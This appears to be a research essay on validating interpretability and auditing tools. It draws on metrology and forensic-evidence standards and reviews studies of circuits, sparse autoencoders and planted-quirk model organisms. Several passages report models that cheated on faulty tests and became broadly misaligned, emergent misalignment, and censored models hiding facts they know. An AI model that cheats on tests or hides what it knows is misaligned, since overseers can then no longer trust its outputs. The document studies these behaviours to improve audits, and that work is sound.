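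Szablewski and colleagues also came close to running a commutability test among planted models. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training until the models within each family showed their quirk about equally often, so that a stronger quirk could not explain a stronger reading. Readings from four tools that use model internals still varied widely across training methods. Which methods produced the easiest and hardest models to read also changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model. Reshuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training does not explain the spread.

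The hardest models to read were usually those made in more realistic ways. The team either inserted the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's original training, instead of adding a separate round afterwards, or trained a fresh model on the outputs of one that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases with models trained the second way, against 41.1% with directly trained ones. These models had about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently, but the evidence suggests that many published successes come from models that are easier to read.

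Researchers can't simply discount results on planted models for being easier to read, because planting can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to read. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares planted models with their originals on general knowledge, conversation, written reasoning and activations. Among 19 of the quirk models, the logit lens, which translates activations into the words a model is inclined to produce, revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). The models that Wang, Bau and Wallace trained to make biased medical decisions showed no consistent pattern. Those biased by race revealed more if they had kept more medical accuracy, while those biased by gender revealed less if they had kept more conversational ability.

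The medical models also showed almost no readable trace in their activations, even without added chat data. Adding it made their written reasoning easier to tell from the original's in all six comparisons, so Wang and colleagues advise against it unless there is a specific need. They prefer to train on pairs of better and worse answers and then to blend the weights of the planted model with those of the original:

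*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*(original) + *q* *W*(planted)

In one model with a bias about age, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.8 did not change how often the bias appeared. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak to count as planted. Such blending may give a better reference material, but interpretability tools may still work differently on blended models than on naturally trained ones, even if the two are similar on a few chosen measures.

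Results on planted models also depend on how the models explain their own decisions. Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, fine-tuned 720 models to follow hidden decision rules and varied whether the models explained their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every tool that used its internals. A benchmark of models that give no explanations can therefore make such tools look more necessary than they would be for a model that explains its decisions truthfully.

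### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers could avoid these problems by testing tools on natural circuits that experts have already explained. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received the components of circuits from six published analyses and had to work out what each component did. Its explanations matched the experts' often enough to look competitive, but a simpler system also looked competitive after receiving a fixed set of results and answering in one pass, without designing any experiments.

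A closer look weakened the apparent success. One attention head had been labeled in published work as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to that position in only 42% of cases, so the agent may have been right to disagree with the label. The agent's underlying model also seemed to have memorized the published answer on at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial cues. Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no expert and tests whether components with the same described function are interchangeable.

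Other natural cases have firmer answers because the evidence comes from outside interpretability. One is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. OpenAI found an internal pattern that becomes more active when this happens, and could make a model less or more aligned by strengthening or weakening it. Nobody writes the broad misbehaviour into the training data, so it is closer to a natural mechanism than a planted preference for Italian food is. But the narrow training may leave its own traces. Minder and colleagues included six such models in their collection, and the activation differences for one trained on risky financial advice decoded to words such as "stocks" and "investments". A tool could therefore pick up the subject of the training without detecting the misalignment.

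A better reference case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave a model 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned in unrelated tests, such as one in which they could frame a colleague for a violation. In some runs, the model never learned to cheat and showed no such change. In others, the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, and the model cheated without becoming broadly misaligned. These last models are a valuable negative control, because a tool that responds to them as strongly as to the misaligned models is probably detecting cheating rather than misalignment.

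Before the reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny also trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents to try to plant the belief that cheating is acceptable. The model endorsed the belief when asked, applied it in related situations and defended it when challenged. It still became misaligned after learning to cheat, and scored worse than models without the planted belief (0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36). In a separate experiment, documents linking cheating to particular ethical views did affect what the model learned later. Passing behavioural checks is therefore weak evidence that a planted belief works inside the model as a natural one would, and the second premise needs more evidence than matching behaviour.

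Some deployed models hide things because their developers trained them to, not because someone wanted to test a tool. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently know the facts. The researchers wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model as an answer key.

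A rough comparison with AuditBench suggests that only some rankings carry over to the censored models. Having the model continue raw text was the most successful method in AuditBench and among the best on the censored models. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation came second in AuditBench, at 53.2%, but on the censored models a version of this method made answers less honest than ordinary questioning did. Sparse autoencoders had helped auditors of planted models, including in a 2025 blind auditing game, but on the censored models they mostly produced features tied to particular words in the text. Simple probes did fairly well at spotting false answers, although their training data had nothing to do with Chinese politics. The two studies differ in models, tasks and scoring, so the rankings may differ for reasons other than planting.

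Researchers can also start from an unwanted behaviour and trace it to its cause. OLMo 2 is an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that one stage of OLMo 2's training made the model comply with harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The team used a direction in the model's activations to rank the 378,000 training examples by how strongly they encouraged this behaviour. Retraining without the top 30,000 reduced harmful responses by 63%. The training data had been generated by 20 models, and leaving out the data from four of them reduced harmful responses by 84%. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes similar cases in frontier and open models, including a tendency to reject true statements. The tendency weakened when the researchers removed some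 of the training data responsible or added examples to balance it.

Retraining confirms a cause much more firmly than an expert's reading of a circuit does. But it identifies the responsible data, and checking a circuit-finding tool requires knowing the responsible components. These cases can therefore be used to check tools that detect a behaviour or trace it to data, but they are less useful for checking tools meant to show how the network produces it.

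### Why failure on a planted case still counts

Planted cases remain useful even if the second premise is false, because a tool's failure on them is easier to interpret than its success. If a tool cannot find a behaviour that training has made exaggerated and easy to read, it will probably not find a fainter natural version. Regnault's comparison of thermometers was similarly one-sided, since it could rule out mercury thermometers but could not prove that air thermometers were correct.

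This defence assumes that the planted case is no harder for the tool than the natural one. That is reasonable for methods that look for differences in activations, because planted mechanisms usually leave strong traces. It is less safe for the logit lens, given Wang and colleagues' damaged models, or for gradient-based circuit-finding methods, given the retrained networks' small gradients. Someone who rejects a tool after a failed test should therefore explain why the test was easy.

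A tool's success on planted behaviours is stronger evidence when it holds across different ways of planting them. If a tool finds the same behaviour in models trained on documents, on transcripts, on pairs of answers and on another model's outputs, then a by-product of any one training method can't explain the result. Szablewski and colleagues recommend varying the training method in this way while holding the strength of the behaviour constant. All the methods may still share some feature that natural training lacks, and only tests on naturally trained models can reveal that.

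### What a commutability test would look like

A direct test would run the same tools on planted and natural cases. Researchers would choose one use, such as detecting whether a model gives answers it knows are false, and two tools that work on different principles. They would run both tools on natural models with varying amounts of the behaviour and fit a line relating the two sets of results, as the enzyme researchers did with patients' serum. Then they would run both tools on planted models with a similar range of behaviour and check whether the results fall within the band around that line.

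Suppose tool B usually scores about half of what tool A scores on the natural models, give or take ten points. If A scores 80 on a planted model, B should score between 30 and 50. If B scores 75 instead, the planted model is not commutable for that pair of tools, and a benchmark of such models would make B look nearly as good as A when it is not. As with the patients' serum, this comparison doesn't require knowing the right answer for the natural models.

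The tools have to work on different principles. If two tools respond to the same trace, both could give inflated readings, and the planted model would still fall on the line. Patchscopes and steering would therefore be a poor pair if both used the same difference in activations. A measure of the model's outward behaviour would be a useful third procedure because it would show whether both readings are too high for the amount of behaviour present.

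Measuring a tool's error rates requires cases where the answer is known. Censored models and the OLMo 2 behaviour could supply positive controls, and the version of OLMo 2 from just before the harmful training stage is a natural negative control. Researchers would fix each tool's threshold in advance, then compare misses and false alarms on the planted and natural sets. They would also check whether the tools rank the same on both sets, because a benchmark that exaggerates every score can still help researchers choose a tool.

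The shortage of natural cases limits what such a test could show. If a tool has a miss rate *p*, the chance that it misses nothing in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a perfect score on 30 natural cases, one can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 10%. With five cases, that upper bound rises to about 45%.

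## Would different laboratories get the same interpretability result?

Calibration on planted or natural cases tests whether a tool's readings are right. People who rely on someone else's reading also need to know whether a second laboratory studying the same model would get the same one. Metrologists have long handled this problem by tying results from different laboratories to a common reference, then checking those ties by having several laboratories measure the same kind of object.

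### From a pharmacy balance to the Planck constant

A pharmacist in Canada who checks a balance with a 1 kg steel weight can trust the weight because a calibration laboratory compared it with a better one, which another laboratory had compared with a better one still. The comparisons lead back to a metal cylinder called K74, Canada's primary national standard, and from there to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris. JCGM calls this metrological traceability, meaning that a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" links a result to a reference. Because traceability is a property of the result, owning a weight calibrated by the American standards institute NIST is not enough to establish it. NIST makes other organizations responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results.

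Since 2019 the calibration chain for mass has ended at the Planck constant, a constant of physics whose value metrologists have fixed by definition. National institutes use experiments to determine mass from it. A Kibble balance weighs an object against an electromagnetic force that depends on the constant. The X-ray crystal density method uses the constant to work out the mass of one silicon atom, then multiplies that by the number of atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere.

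Each comparison in the chain adds uncertainty:

*u*(result)² = *u*(reference)² + *u*(comparison)²

If the reference is uncertain by 20 µg and the comparison adds 10 µg, the result is uncertain by about 22 µg. No later step can bring the uncertainty below 20 µg. Laboratories usually state an expanded uncertainty, which is twice the standard uncertainty and gives a range with about 95% confidence. The limits for weights in the table follow the International Organization of Legal Metrology's specification.

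| Link in the chain | Expanded uncertainty at 1 kg |
|---|---|
| International value of the kilogram | 0.04 mg |
| Class E1 weight, kept by top calibration laboratories | At most 0.17 mg |
| Class E2 weight | At most 0.53 mg |
| Class F1 weight, used to check a good balance | At most 1.7 mg |

If the pharmacist's balance displays steps of 10 mg, rounding alone raises the expanded uncertainty to about 6 mg, about 150 times the uncertainty at the top of the chain. That is good enough for most purposes. A traceable result can be imprecise, as long as its stated uncertainty includes the uncertainty from every link.

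### How laboratories compare results

The international standard ISO 5725 separates two kinds of agreement. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one operator applies a method to identical items in the same laboratory, with the same equipment, over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories, operators and equipment apply the method to identical items. Their variances are related by

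*s*²(reproducibility) = *s*²(repeatability) + *s*²(between laboratories)

A laboratory can reduce the effect of its repeatability error by averaging more runs, but it cannot detect the between-laboratory term by working alone.

National institutes look for that term in key comparisons. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição et al., 2026) describes the latest one for mass. Ten institutes, including BIPM, determined the masses of their own 1 kg standards, six with Kibble balances, one with a related device and three with silicon spheres. They sent the standards to BIPM, which compared them with one another and with its own working standards. The organizers also asked the institutes to check that the standards had not changed in transit.

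The ten participants' measurements are not fully independent. The Taiwanese institute measured only the surface layer of the sphere it used, and relied on values for the sphere's volume and atomic spacing that trace back to the German institute. An error in the German figures could therefore affect both results.

In 2017, when metrologists were preparing the new definition of the kilogram, the eight results for the Planck constant disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties allowed. If each institute had calibrated weights from its own experiment, the kilogram would have varied from country to country. BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) explains that all institutes instead base their calibrations on an average of the experiments. The average has a standard uncertainty of 20 µg, large enough to bring the most accurate experiments into agreement.

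Setting the consensus value involves some judgement. BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) averages three key comparisons, which put the old platinum-alloy cylinder at 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 µg below one kilogram. The mean is about 15 µg, but the task group used 12 because it had agreed to review large changes and, if necessary, limit them to 5 µg at a time. The difference is small compared with the stated uncertainty, and anyone can see how it arose. BIPM intends to use the consensus value only until the institutes' results agree within the uncertainties they claim. Some institutes have already found causes of their scatter, and NIST's investigations cut the unexplained part of its uncertainty from 24.3 to 8.8 parts per billion.

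Ordinary laboratories take proficiency tests instead. An organizer sends them the same item, or portions of the same material, and compares each result with an assigned value. A common score is *z* = (result − assigned value)/σ, where σ is the spread the organizer considers acceptable. A score beyond ±2 is usually a warning, and one beyond ±3 requires action.

### Scoring two interpretability laboratories

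Another score, the normalized error, uses the uncertainties that the laboratories themselves claim. Suppose that two laboratories use activation patching to measure how much of a model's preference for the right answer depends on one attention head. With invented numbers, laboratory A reports 0.62 ± 0.04 and laboratory B reports 0.74 ± 0.05, both with expanded uncertainties:

*E* = |0.62 − 0.74| / √(0.04² + 0.05²) = 0.12 / 0.064 ≈ 1.9

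A normalized error above 1 means that the laboratories disagree by more than their uncertainties can explain. It does not show which is wrong. Both may be right about slightly different quantities, or both may have left a source of error out of their uncertainties. Had each claimed ±0.09, the normalized error would have been 0.94 and they would have counted as agreeing. A laboratory can therefore pass by claiming a large enough uncertainty. A *z*-score prevents this because the organizer sets σ.

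For this score to mean anything, A and B would have to settle several things before they start:

- the exact model, down to the version of its weights and the numerical precision
- the prompts, or the range of prompts and wordings they want to generalize to
- the attention head, the position in the text and the score for the model's preference
- the activations that replace the originals
- which sources of variation the ± covers, such as the choice of prompts, random seeds and settings

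Two laboratories comparing an interpretability result should not fix every detail of the method. If both run the same code on the same prompts with the same seed, they will mostly be testing whether their computers work the same way. The institutes that compare kilogram measurements agree on the quantity and the value of the Planck constant but build different apparatus, so matching results are evidence about the mass.

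Many interpretability results are lists, such as the connections in a circuit or the features in a dictionary. Researchers usually compare two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of items they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten connections that share seven have an index of 7/13, or about 0.54. To reach 0.8, they would have to share at least nine. Laboratories would also need to know how much two lists would overlap by chance.

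### How far do circuits agree?

Most of the evidence comes from single groups that repeated their own searches, so it falls between repeatability and reproducibility. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used EAP-IG and related gradient methods to search for circuits for three language tasks in GPT-2 Small and in two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. When they drew 100 new samples, with replacement, from the same prompts, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The average was 0.79 with new datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

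Surprisingly, resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than replacing them did. This may be because sampling with replacement leaves out more than a third of the prompts and repeats others, so each search uses fewer distinct prompts. Some of the variation also comes from the model itself. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 Small, the effect of a connection varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With a fast gradient approximation, it often varied by more than the average.

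Changing the method had a larger effect. One task asks the model to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on this task in a Llama model. Six produced circuits that reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 19% or 20%. One of the six was the median circuit, which served as the reference, and the other five overlapped with it by only 0.09 to 0.57. Two laboratories using different reasonable defaults could therefore publish largely different circuits that appear equally faithful to the model.

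Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They acknowledge that the index counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by connections that vary between resamples.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that a better method can remove part of the problem. EAP-IG moves in steps from an altered prompt to the normal one and gives the gradient at each step equal weight. The paper's method, CEAP, weights each step by how much the activation changes during it. On separate samples of 1,000 prompts from the same pool, CEAP's circuits agreed with one another at least as well as EAP-IG's, and often better.

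Rewording the prompts caused a different kind of variation. In GPT-2 Small, the templates for a subject-verb agreement task fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. If the model does the same task in different ways depending on the wording, laboratories that choose different templates are measuring different things, and no improvement in the algorithm will make their circuits converge. Méloux and colleagues found a more reassuring 0.80 for paraphrases, but they did not paraphrase the subject-verb task, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets.

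*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found that agreement between examples also depends on the size of the parts. The study covered six tasks in five models and kept the top 10% of parts for each example as its circuit. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of the parts in each example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. When the parts were single neurons, the figure was 3.9%.

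The agreement between the coarse circuits is less impressive than it looks. With EAP-IG, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than disabling the circuits of other tasks. Largely the same MLP blocks appeared in every circuit, whatever the task. Li and Subramani also found that EAP-IG and another method, relevance patching, produced circuits for the same task with an index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. A laboratory's result may therefore depend more on its method than on the task it studies.

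Even the way results are compared can create agreement. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to choose the next step in simple logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The index for the ten attention heads that mattered most in each model was 0.67. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by their order in its list, which was the same for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.03.

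Sheng and Fu also extracted a circuit twice from the same model and compared groups of connections. The overlap index was 0.78 to 0.80, close to the threshold that Méloux and colleagues suggest, but in the sparse model random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap score is hard to interpret without such a baseline. Sheng and Fu want papers to report the baseline, along with the rules for extracting the circuit and breaking ties.

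Laboratories may agree more on the algorithm a model follows than on the attention heads that carry it out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through the training of models of different sizes and found that the algorithm and the types of component could persist even when the particular heads changed. A proficiency test would have to specify whether it scores agreement on the algorithm or on the heads.

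### Same data, different features

Sparse autoencoders add another source of variation, because researchers have to train the instrument. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. They compared features by the direction each one reads from the activation and by the direction it writes back, and counted a feature as shared if both comparisons matched it to the same close counterpart in the other autoencoder. Two autoencoders trained on a small model, Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%.

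When nine autoencoders were trained with different random seeds, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, and the popular TopK type was less consistent than older designs. Many of the unshared features still had clear, high-scoring explanations, so a convincing label is not a sign that another laboratory would find the same feature.

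Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection. They suspect this is why one study succeeded in matching features between the collection's layers. A shared seed can create agreement just as resold antibodies can.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures probably because the autoencoders had fewer features and the test compared only the directions that features write back.

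Removing some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. Two surveyors who map the same field with different axes will record different coordinates. Similarly, some features may be unstable because nothing in the data makes one set of axes better than another.

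A second laboratory could therefore confirm that an activation contains something in a certain region, or that it contains one of the stable features. It could not confirm a claim about an unstable feature with an autoencoder of its own. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that autoencoders that function alike need not have the same features, so matching performance scores cannot replace a direct comparison. (Whether autoencoders are useful despite this is a separate question.)

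### Who has repeated circuit tracing?

Circuit tracing is the best example of different groups repeating one another's work. Anthropic introduced the method on its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, later reported that replications in open models reproduced many of the original findings, with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", and there was also a shortcut that went straight from Dallas to Austin.

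This is good evidence that the method works outside the company that invented it, but weaker evidence of reproducibility in the sense of ISO 5725, because the groups did not measure identical items. If Gemma had shown no Texas step, that might have been because Gemma works differently from Claude.

The groups wrote some of the software separately. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme released one library, EleutherAI released another, and Goodfire wrote its own. Anthropic says anyone can use the first library through Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the graphs. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs there when Lindsey and colleagues wrote. But people who use the same software and the same trained replacement model share any faults in them, so these graphs do not count as thousands of independent confirmations.

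Goodfire came closest to comparing different groups' results on the same model and task. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies circuit tracing to the war-year task in GPT-2 Small, for which Michael Hanna and colleagues had worked out a circuit by other means in 2023. Hanna's group had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire also found features that promote later years. But some of its most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, while another had an effect only when the starting year was 11. One feature preferred even numbers after odd ones, which does not help in choosing a later year.

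Goodfire concludes that the results "replicate and validate" the method's ability to find structure, while noting the differences. Both statements are fair, but a reader cannot tell whether the replication passed, because Goodfire compared the patterns by eye and set no threshold for failure. The comparison also changed several things at once. For example, Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, while the earlier team combined many. Goodfire suggests that more prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

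Lindsey and colleagues describe another disagreement between methods. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Circuit tracing on addition instead yields features that act like entries in a lookup table. The replacement model used in circuit tracing can match the original model's answer on each prompt without preserving the geometry of the original's representations, which would explain the conflict. Two laboratories using different tools might each get repeatable results and still disagree about how the model adds.

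### What could laboratories share?

There is no unit of deception or flattery, so interpretability measurements cannot be traced to a constant of nature such as the Planck constant. However, *What metrological traceability is and what it is not* (Theodorsson, 2022) also accepts tracing a measurement to the certified value of a reference material. Interpretability researchers could supply such materials more easily than chemists can, because a file of model weights can be copied exactly and does not wear out.

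GPT-2 Small serves as an informal shared model, but nobody has certified what its circuits are. The retrained networks in InterpBench come closer to certified reference materials because their makers know the intended circuits. Laboratories could test themselves on such networks without being told those circuits. As with processed serum, agreement on them might not carry over to naturally trained models, so a proficiency test would need both kinds of network.

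Laboratories could test their analysis separately from their extraction by running their probes, autoencoders or description tools on the same file of activations. If they agreed on the shared file but disagreed when each extracted its own activations, the difference would come from the extraction, perhaps from the choice of layer or the handling of the prompt. A shared file cannot test patching or steering, which require running the model.

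The MicroArray Quality Control project shows that laboratories can learn a good deal from a shared sample with no certified values. Microarrays are chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and in the early 2000s biologists worried that different brands gave different lists of active genes. The US Food and Drug Administration led the project, which published its main results in 2006. It sent laboratories two reference samples of RNA, the molecule that cells copy from active genes, one from a mix of human cell lines and the other from brain tissue. Several laboratories tested each of the main brands.

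The project also sent out mixtures of the two samples in proportions of 3:1 and 1:3. If a gene was more active in the first sample than in the second, its readings should fall steadily from the first sample through the mixtures to the second. The project could therefore tell that a laboratory had made an error if its readings went up and down, even though nobody knew the true activity of every gene.

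Interpretability researchers could do something similar with blends of a planted model and its original, like those Wang and colleagues made. An organizer would send out several unlabelled blends, and each laboratory should be able to use its readings to rank them by their share of the planted model. The organizer could check only the ranking, because a behaviour may not weaken in proportion to that share.

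In the microarray project, laboratories' lists of genes agreed much better when they ranked genes by the size of the difference between the two samples than when they ranked them by its statistical significance. The samples were very different from each other, which made the test easier than comparing tissue from patients. Critics objected that a ranking can be reproducible without being correct. The same objection applies to a tie-breaking rule that raises the overlap between circuits.

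If laboratories still disagreed, they could adopt a consensus value, as the mass institutes did. For circuits, this might be a list of how often each connection appeared across laboratories, which fits Méloux and colleagues' suggestion of reporting a distribution over possible circuits. For autoencoders, Gerasimov and colleagues have built something similar within one laboratory. They pooled features from many runs and made a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

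The reliability of such a consensus depends on how independent the results are. Kibble balances and silicon spheres work on different principles, so they are unlikely to share an error, whereas several laboratories using EAP-IG could easily make the same one. Averaging also requires that every laboratory measure the same quantity. If a model uses one circuit for some wordings of a task and a different circuit for others, as Wu and colleagues found, an average of the two could describe a circuit that the model never uses.

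## What would forensic science require of interpretability evidence in an audit?

An alignment audit investigates whether a model that appears well behaved is pursuing objectives its developers did not intend. The people who act on an audit, such as executives deciding whether to release the model, can seldom check the auditors' readings themselves. Jurors are in the same position when a fingerprint examiner testifies. American courts and scientific advisers have spent decades working out what such a witness should have to show, partly because untested methods had helped convict innocent people.

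### How American courts screen experts

For much of the twentieth century, many American courts followed a 1923 ruling, *Frye v. United States*, and asked whether a method had gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced that test. Trial judges now had to decide whether the expert's method was scientifically valid. The Court suggested that they consider:

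- whether people can test the method, and have done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people apply it
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

No single factor is decisive. General acceptance is still one of the factors, but a method can gain it through black-boxing alone, without anyone measuring how often the method is wrong.

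Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in December 2023, the party offering an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each of four requirements: it will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case. Many judges had been letting juries weigh gaps in an expert's data or careless use of a method. The amendment makes clear that judges must settle these questions before the jury hears the expert.

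*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) describes how the amendment came about, as told by the law professor who serves as reporter to the committee that drafts evidence rules. In 2016 the geneticist Eric Lander, who was helping to lead a White House review of forensic science, asked Capra whether the committee could change a comma in Rule 702 and attach a long note on forensic reliability. It could not, but Capra later drafted a separate rule requiring empirical studies to show that a forensic method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate. The committee rejected the draft, partly because it overlapped with Rule 702 and nobody could say exactly which methods counted as forensic.

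The committee also rejected a ban on overstated conclusions, which the Department of Justice opposed, although Capra had found overstatement by forensic experts in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases. It compromised on a small change of wording and an official note. Under the note, judges should obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible, and forensic experts should not claim complete certainty if their method is subjective.

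### When no expert takes the stand

Rule 702 applies to experts, so it doesn't cover a non-expert who reports what a machine concluded. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, relays law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

Proposed Rule 707, which went out for public comment in August 2025, would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The first version exempted "the output of basic scientific instruments", according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, so a thermometer reading would have needed no proof of reliability. The exemption would have given legal effect to black-boxing, but its wording did not explain how an instrument comes to count as basic.

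Most commentators thought "machine-generated" too broad, and they disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admitted without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) responded with a draft limited to artificial intelligence. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances accepts other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft replaces the exemption for instruments with one for facts subject to judicial notice, meaning facts that nobody could reasonably dispute. A device would then be exempt because its reliability was beyond reasonable dispute, which is a better test than whether it seems basic.

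The committee's draft note suggests questions that would apply to an interpretability tool almost unchanged. They include whether people have validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have access to the tool and have tested it. The note adds that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find the method unproven, but that validation studies showing a low error rate may overcome the problem.

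The rule is a long way from taking effect. In May 2026 the committee decided not to put the new draft out for comment, and in June its parent committee sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

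### A century of fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, the often smudged or partial mark left at a crime scene, with a clean print from a known person, and judge whether the same finger made both. They had been giving evidence for about a hundred years before anyone ran a large study of how often they were wrong, and for decades they told juries the method was infallible.

Doubts about such methods grew because of DNA analysis, which had started badly itself. When prosecutors introduced it in the late 1980s, laboratories had no validated procedure for declaring that two DNA patterns matched, and in 1989 a New York court refused to admit it. Scientists then worked out reliable procedures, and DNA became good enough to check other methods. By 2016 it had led to the exoneration of 342 convicted people, as PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) reports, and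 many of their convictions had relied in part on faulty forensic testimony. (PCAST is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and this was the review that Lander helped to lead.)

In 2002 the FBI used DNA to re-examine hairs that its own examiners had compared under a microscope. Of the 80 pairs the examiners had found indistinguishable, nine (11%) came from different people. That percentage depends on how often the police had the right suspect as well as on the examiners' skill, so it does not show how often an examiner would match two hairs from different people.

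In 2009 the National Research Council published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a study that Congress had ordered. The council found that many disciplines had no proper way to determine error rates and little research to support their claims, and it blamed the whole system instead of a few bad analysts. Fingerprint examiners, led by the FBI Laboratory, responded by measuring their errors.

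PCAST's 2016 report distinguishes a method's foundational validity from its validity as applied. A method is foundationally valid if empirical studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and have measured each of these at a level good enough for the intended use. It is valid as applied if the particular examiner can use it reliably, did so in the case at hand, and claims no more for the result than the studies support. A foundationally valid method therefore fails as applied if the examiner is untrained. PCAST holds that experience, certification, standard protocols and agreement among practitioners cannot replace evidence of accuracy.

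How people test a method depends on how much judgement it needs. DNA analysis of one person's sample follows precisely defined steps, so researchers can measure the reliability of each. A fingerprint examiner decides which features matter and how much similarity is enough for a match, and nobody can inspect those decisions separately. PCAST therefore treats the examiner's reasoning as a black box and asks for studies in which many examiners judge many samples whose true source the researchers know.

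| Method | False-positive rate | PCAST's verdict in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one or two people | Chance matches extremely rare; human error more likely | Valid |
| Fingerprints | 1 in 604 in one study, 1 in 24 in another | Valid, but with substantial error |
| Firearms | 1 in 66 in the only suitable study | Not yet established |
| Bitemarks | Typically above 1 in 10 | Far from valid |
| Shoeprints, matched to one particular shoe | No suitable studies | Not valid |

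### How examiner studies count errors

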